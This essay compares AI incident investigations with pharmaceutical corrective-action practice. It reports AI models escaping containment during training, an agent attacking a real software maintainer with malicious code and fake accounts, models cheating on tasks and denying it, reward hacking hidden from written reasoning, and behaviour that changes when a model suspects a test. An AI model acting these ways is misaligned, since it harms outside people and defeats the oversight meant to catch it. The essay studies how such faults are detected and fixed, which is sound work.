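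OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also reports that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a proper effectiveness check, because attacking the barrier every day reveals more than waiting for an escape. The test depends on the models doing their best and reporting what they find. If a model had a reason to conceal a gap, its clean results would be weak evidence that the containment works, so OpenAI would need to leave a few known gaps without telling the model and see whether it reported them.

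### Whether September was a recurrence

The August protocols were meant to prevent loss of control during training, but they were not enough, because the September agent got out during training. They may still have helped OpenAI notice the September incident or stop it sooner. The July and September incidents may have had different technical causes, and the September agent did much less harm, as far as OpenAI has disclosed.

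It is too early to conclude that the October measures work. Suppose the old controls would have let through one serious escape every ten weeks on average, roughly the gap between July and September. If escapes happen independently and the new measures achieve nothing, the chance of no serious escapes in the nine weeks after training resumed is e^(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. OpenAI would need about 30 weeks without a serious escape to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

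Assuming a constant rate favors OpenAI. After 30 weeks, the company will probably be training more capable models, and a barrier that contained an earlier model may not contain them. A drug plant's valve doesn't have this problem, because the residue doesn't get harder to control from year to year.

### Where the AI cases resemble the drug cases

In all three AI cases, the company removed the immediate problem before it could establish the cause. That is the right order, and software makes it unusually easy, but that ease may tempt a company to stop before it finds the cause. Restoring ChatGPT's old model dealt with the complaints about the April update, and any further work on the cause then competed with work on the next release. K.C. Pharmaceuticals failed to complete some of the work it had promised, even with an FDA warning letter as a reminder.

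AI companies and drug manufacturers can both release a product despite signs of a problem. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong before the April update went out, but they had no power to block it. A drug plant's quality unit does have this power, but the unit at OraLabs released lots in which tests had found microbes, apparently because it wasn't suspicious enough. A company would need reviewers who recognize signs of a problem and have the authority to stop the release.

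The companies also tended to broaden their fixes after each failure, as CareFusion broadened its investigation after FDA objected. OpenAI tightened its protocols after July and went further after September. xAI controlled changes to the prompt after May and rebuilt more of the system after July. Each new measure was sensible, but it came after an event that a wider search might have prevented. That is easy to say in hindsight. Companies can't investigate every weakness that resembles the last one, and nobody knows how many incidents the earlier measures prevented.

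### Where the AI cases are better

The most obvious advantage of the AI companies' responses is that the companies published their own accounts, while the drug firms' side is known mainly through FDA's paraphrases. OpenAI volunteered the unflattering facts that it had overridden its testers and, later, that an assumption in its own safety case was wrong. Other companies can learn from such detail, but a drug maker reading a warning letter often can't see the name of the product.

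OpenAI also paused development of its most capable models before it knew how far the September problem extended. By contrast, K.C. Pharmaceuticals went on releasing drugs after failed media fills, and Sun kept filling vials on the Halol line while it looked for the source of the metal particles. The comparison is slightly generous to OpenAI, because pausing development of future models does not immediately cut off sales of current ones, but an 11-day delay is still a real setback in a fast-moving industry.

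Published post-mortems are limited because the company chooses what goes in them. Sycophancy was already obvious to ChatGPT's users and Grok's posts were public, so OpenAI and xAI had to say something. Disclosures about training runs deserve more credit, because outsiders are less likely to discover those events. But readers still can't know which incidents a company left out or never noticed. FDA had to compare Jabil's batch record with other records to discover that the batch record omitted most of the operators' interventions, and readers of a post-mortem can't make that kind of comparison.

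Explaining the cause of an incident openly also does not show that the fix worked. OpenAI and xAI explained what they had changed within days of these incidents, when anyone could report at most that the immediate problem had stopped. A second report six or twelve months later would be much more useful, because it could state which of the promised measures were in place, what the new tests had found, and whether anything similar had happened since. OpenAI's November account partly does this, since it describes measures in use and came seven weeks after training resumed.

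### Certificates and incidents

Comparing these records with the companies' management-system certificates would show very little, because a certified company can still have serious incidents, just as a certified factory can have injuries. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and was investigating its models' break-ins to real computer systems the following year.

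This does not show that the certificate failed. Anthropic might have had more incidents without it, and the certified procedures might have helped the company find the ones it disclosed. OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophancy incident mention no such certificate. Even if one had covered the team that trained the update, an auditor could have approved the release process, because OpenAI followed that process and it included no test for sycophancy.

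Comparing the number of incidents at certified and uncertified companies would be no better. A company with a billion users has more opportunities for failure than one with a million, and a company that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't. Viswanathan and colleagues had injury figures from many workplaces, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and they do not yet count incidents the same way.

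## Whether an AI fault can be traced and shown to be fixed

A drug plant has four advantages over an AI developer in showing that it has fixed a fault. It has a written specification for the product, and it can usually trace a failure to a machine, a material or a person. Its process stays much the same from batch to batch, and it can test the same drug that patients will take. But unlike a drug maker, who cannot make the same batch twice, an AI developer can copy the model that failed, put the copy back in the same situation a thousand times and observe what it does.

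### Requirements without limits

A drug specification sets numerical limits and a test method, so a tablet's strength is either within the limits or outside them. Developers of general-purpose AI models write many of their requirements in prose. For example, in the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave "consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

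This requirement sets no limit on how much inconsistency is acceptable. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. It found that this had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A quality unit could not decide whether to reject a batch from a figure like this alone.

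Some AI requirements are as precise as those in drug manufacturing. A program written by a coding agent either passes its tests or fails them, and the rules of a security exercise can list the computers the agent may attack. A developer can also check such a requirement on thousands of tasks, whereas many drug tests destroy the sample and so can be run on only part of a batch. Whether a company can show that it has fixed a fault therefore depends partly on the fault. It can easily test whether an AI still gives customers an outdated returns policy, but it would have more trouble testing whether the AI still tends to flatter people.

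### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a clear violation to investigate. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

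Part of the cause was that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. AISI has since ended its practice of leaving internet access on, which is a strong remedy because it does not depend on how the model behaves. But it does not explain why the model attacked strangers.

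The model had called its targets "personas" in its written reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise, which suggested an honest mistake. If it was one, better information should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

An agent on a long task can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately,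 they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. That result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

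So the mistaken belief can't be the whole cause, and a fix that only gave the model better information would probably have failed. Drug investigators rarely get evidence this direct. Sun didn't learn that its first explanation for the metal particles at Halol was inadequate until more particles appeared months later.

But the replay did not reveal the root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used the most, and every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers use such assistants too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably came from a drive to complete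 the task, but they could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. A drug investigator in the same position would know which valve held the residue but not why the engineers had built it that way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems as causes of that summer's incidents, along with weaknesses in operational security. Anthropic has its own training records, but finding what in the training produced an alignment problem is harder than naming it, because a model learns from a huge number of tasks and each may change its behaviour only slightly. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy was not obvious even to OpenAI.

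Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its stated purpose is to help developers address the root cause of misaligned traits. It is too early to know whether companies can use the framework to investigate an incident in a large commercial model.

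### Asking the model and searching its records

Questioning the microbiologist at Laboratorios Jaloma exposed the invented samples, but questioning a model is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks did cheat, and most did not admit it when asked. In the replay, Mythos 5 often described an attack as harmful and then carried it out. A company that checks a fix by asking the model what it would do could therefore get the right answer even though the fault remains.

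An AI company can search its records much more easily than a drug plant can, and can cover far more of them than a drug investigator could read. After Anthropic found that its first search had missed an incident, it widened the search from about 141,000 test transcripts to 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

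The search found all four known incidents again, which is a partial test of its reliability. But four is a small sample, and a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. One Claude model was also judging others, so if they shared a habit of finding excuses for an attack, the reviewer might accept the excuse. Anthropic could test for this by planting more known cases among the records, including some where the written reasoning sounds innocent.

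### A process that keeps changing

A drug plant can use a cleaning procedure for years once it has shown that the procedure works, but AI developers replace their models every few months. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 happened in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A fix for one version may not work in the next, because further training can bring back an old fault or create a new one.

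A model is more stable than a drug plant in one respect, though, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. They do not wear down like the filling machines at Halol, or revert between inspections as staff practices can. A developer who has kept the weights can test exactly the same model a year later.

Everything around the model changes, including its instructions, its tools and what people ask of it. Grok's trouble in July 2025 came from old instructions in the code around the chatbot. A company should therefore record which model version and setup an effectiveness check covered, and repeat the check when either changes. Drug makers similarly revalidate a process after replacing equipment.

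### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The table shows the changes over the run, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

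| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose by the same 26 per cent as the associated features, to 126. The shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

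In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence, though from one small run, that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research, from 2025, in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

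A hospital that punished nurses for reporting mistakes would similarly get fewer reports and perhaps just as many mistakes. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, which the model could not improve by leaving something out of its reasoning. A sound effectiveness check needs at least one measure that the fix does not act on directly.

Written reasoning can mislead a reader even without such a penalty. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Future investigators may therefore have less evidence than AISI had in July.

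### When the model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out how common this kind of attack was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, in none. Managers at a drug plant with results like these would want to close the investigation.

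The newer models, however, were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have learned to leave strangers alone or to recognise when someone is checking, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

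A model may also suspect that the people it is attacking do not exist, which can make it look more dangerous in a test than it is, rather than safer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. It might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

Even a rate of zero isn't proof of good behaviour, because the model may have been stopped by obstacles that a more capable one might get past. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as lacking the access it needed. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted delivery in 7 and 32 per cent of runs respectively.

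A simpler experiment varied only whether the model was told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When told in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the difference is real, a test that was obvious to the model would have missed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating.

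The operators at Halol who spent more than three hours on a 51-minute job were probably responding to the same kind of pressure. An FDA investigator can wait for staff to forget that anyone is watching, but a model that recognises the form of a test may recognise it every time. A developer can make the test harder to recognise, such as by building it from records of real use, and can watch for the fault in real use after release. Repeating a test with and without a line like peralice's gives a rough idea of how much the model's behaviour depends on being tested.

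AISI's researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had made a similar claim in July about targets that were real.

### How many clean runs are enough

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. Applying the earlier drug-batch calculation to these rates gives the number of clean runs a developer would need for a useless fix to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

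| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Independent clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

If the fix does nothing, each run of Fable 5.2 has a 95.9 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that 72 runs are all clean is just under 5 per cent (0.959^72). A developer can easily do 72 runs, and even 373 would not be much work. A drug plant that makes two batches a week would need more than eight months to make 72 batches.

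But the calculation only works if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. They share the same weights, instructions and task, and differ mainly in the model's random choices of words. If the developer turned that randomness off, 72 runs could come out almost identical, in which case they would provide about as much evidence as one run. With the randomness on, they show how the model behaves in that scenario but provide very little evidence about other scenarios.

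This matters because cheating tends to cluster in particular environments. On a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, but hardly ever outside two environments. Gray Swan's 4.1 per cent could come from a similar pattern. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios, and never in the other 24, would have a rate of 4 per cent. Its fault would show up in a single run of that one scenario but not in 72 runs of the others.

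Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always cheats in 4.1 per cent of the situations it meets and never in the rest. A developer tests a fix by picking ten situations at random and running each 100 times. A useless fix will pass if none of the ten situations triggers the fault, and the chance of that is 0.959^10, or about 66 per cent. If the 1,000 runs were independent, it would have practically no chance of passing. Running 72 different situations once each would be a far better test.

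The number of clean runs needed rises again if the model can tell when it is being tested. If it recognises four tests in five and never shows the fault in those, a fault that affects 4.1 per cent of ordinary runs will appear in only 0.82 per cent of test runs. The developer then needs 364 independent clean runs instead of 72. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show that the fault is fixed.

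The people who grade the runs also have to notice the cheating. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grading software had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's accounts of its work were so convincing that the software seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had used different numbers from the ones it reported.

### Medical devices under CAPA rules

AI medical devices are the closest existing example of AI regulated much as drugs are, because their makers already have to follow CAPA rules. Those rules suit faults in the product itself. If a programming error stops a sepsis alert from reaching the nurses, the hospital can complain, and the manufacturer has to find the error, correct it and check the correction. FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records.

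FDA also handles products that keep changing through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance the changes it intends to make to its software. Liu points out that a problem clinicians discover in use may fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer may then have to revise the plan or make a new submission to the regulator.

However, whether an alert helps patients depends in large part on the hospital, which can set the score that triggers the alert and decide who responds to it. These decisions are outside the manufacturer's CAPA system. After the maker of the Epic Sepsis Model replaced it, a study at several hospitals found that the new version was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without. But its performance varied markedly between hospitals, and it still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were correct. The study recommended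 that hospitals validate the model locally. Liu adds that hospitals had to work out new alert thresholds and decide how to interpret records made under the old model.

The same software can work at one hospital and not at another because the disease it detects is rarer there. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly raises an alert for 10 per cent of other patients. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half are correct. At a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have it, the model gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven is correct, and nurses may soon start to ignore them. The manufacturer could have tested its fix honestly at the first hospital and closed the investigation without finding this problem.

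How quickly staff respond also seems to matter. In a study of 590,736 patients monitored by another warning system, TREWS, having a provider confirm a sepsis alert within three hours was associated with a hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower. Part of this difference may be because better-run wards both confirm alerts faster and treat patients better. But if a ward takes six hours to respond, the manufacturer cannot fix that by changing the software.

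Liu proposes that institutions decide before deployment which signals will require a response. A signal could be an update that might affect performance, a monitored error rate that crosses a preset limit, or a single serious case, such as a patient who goes into septic shock without an alert. A named party, either the manufacturer or the hospital depending on the problem, would have to respond by a deadline and record its reasons, even if it decided to do nothing. This process would cover cases like the first Epic model's poor performance. Liu says future work should test the proposal.

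Hospitals have even more to do when the software is not a regulated device. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, sometimes invent findings or leave things out, and many of them fall outside device regulation. In one health system, more than 10,000 doctors used them 2.5 million times within a year. Nobody can check that many notes, so the hospital has to take samples. If it reviewed one note in every thousand, it would read 2,500 a year. An error that affected one note in 10,000 would end up in about 250 patients' records, and the reviewers would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing none of them.
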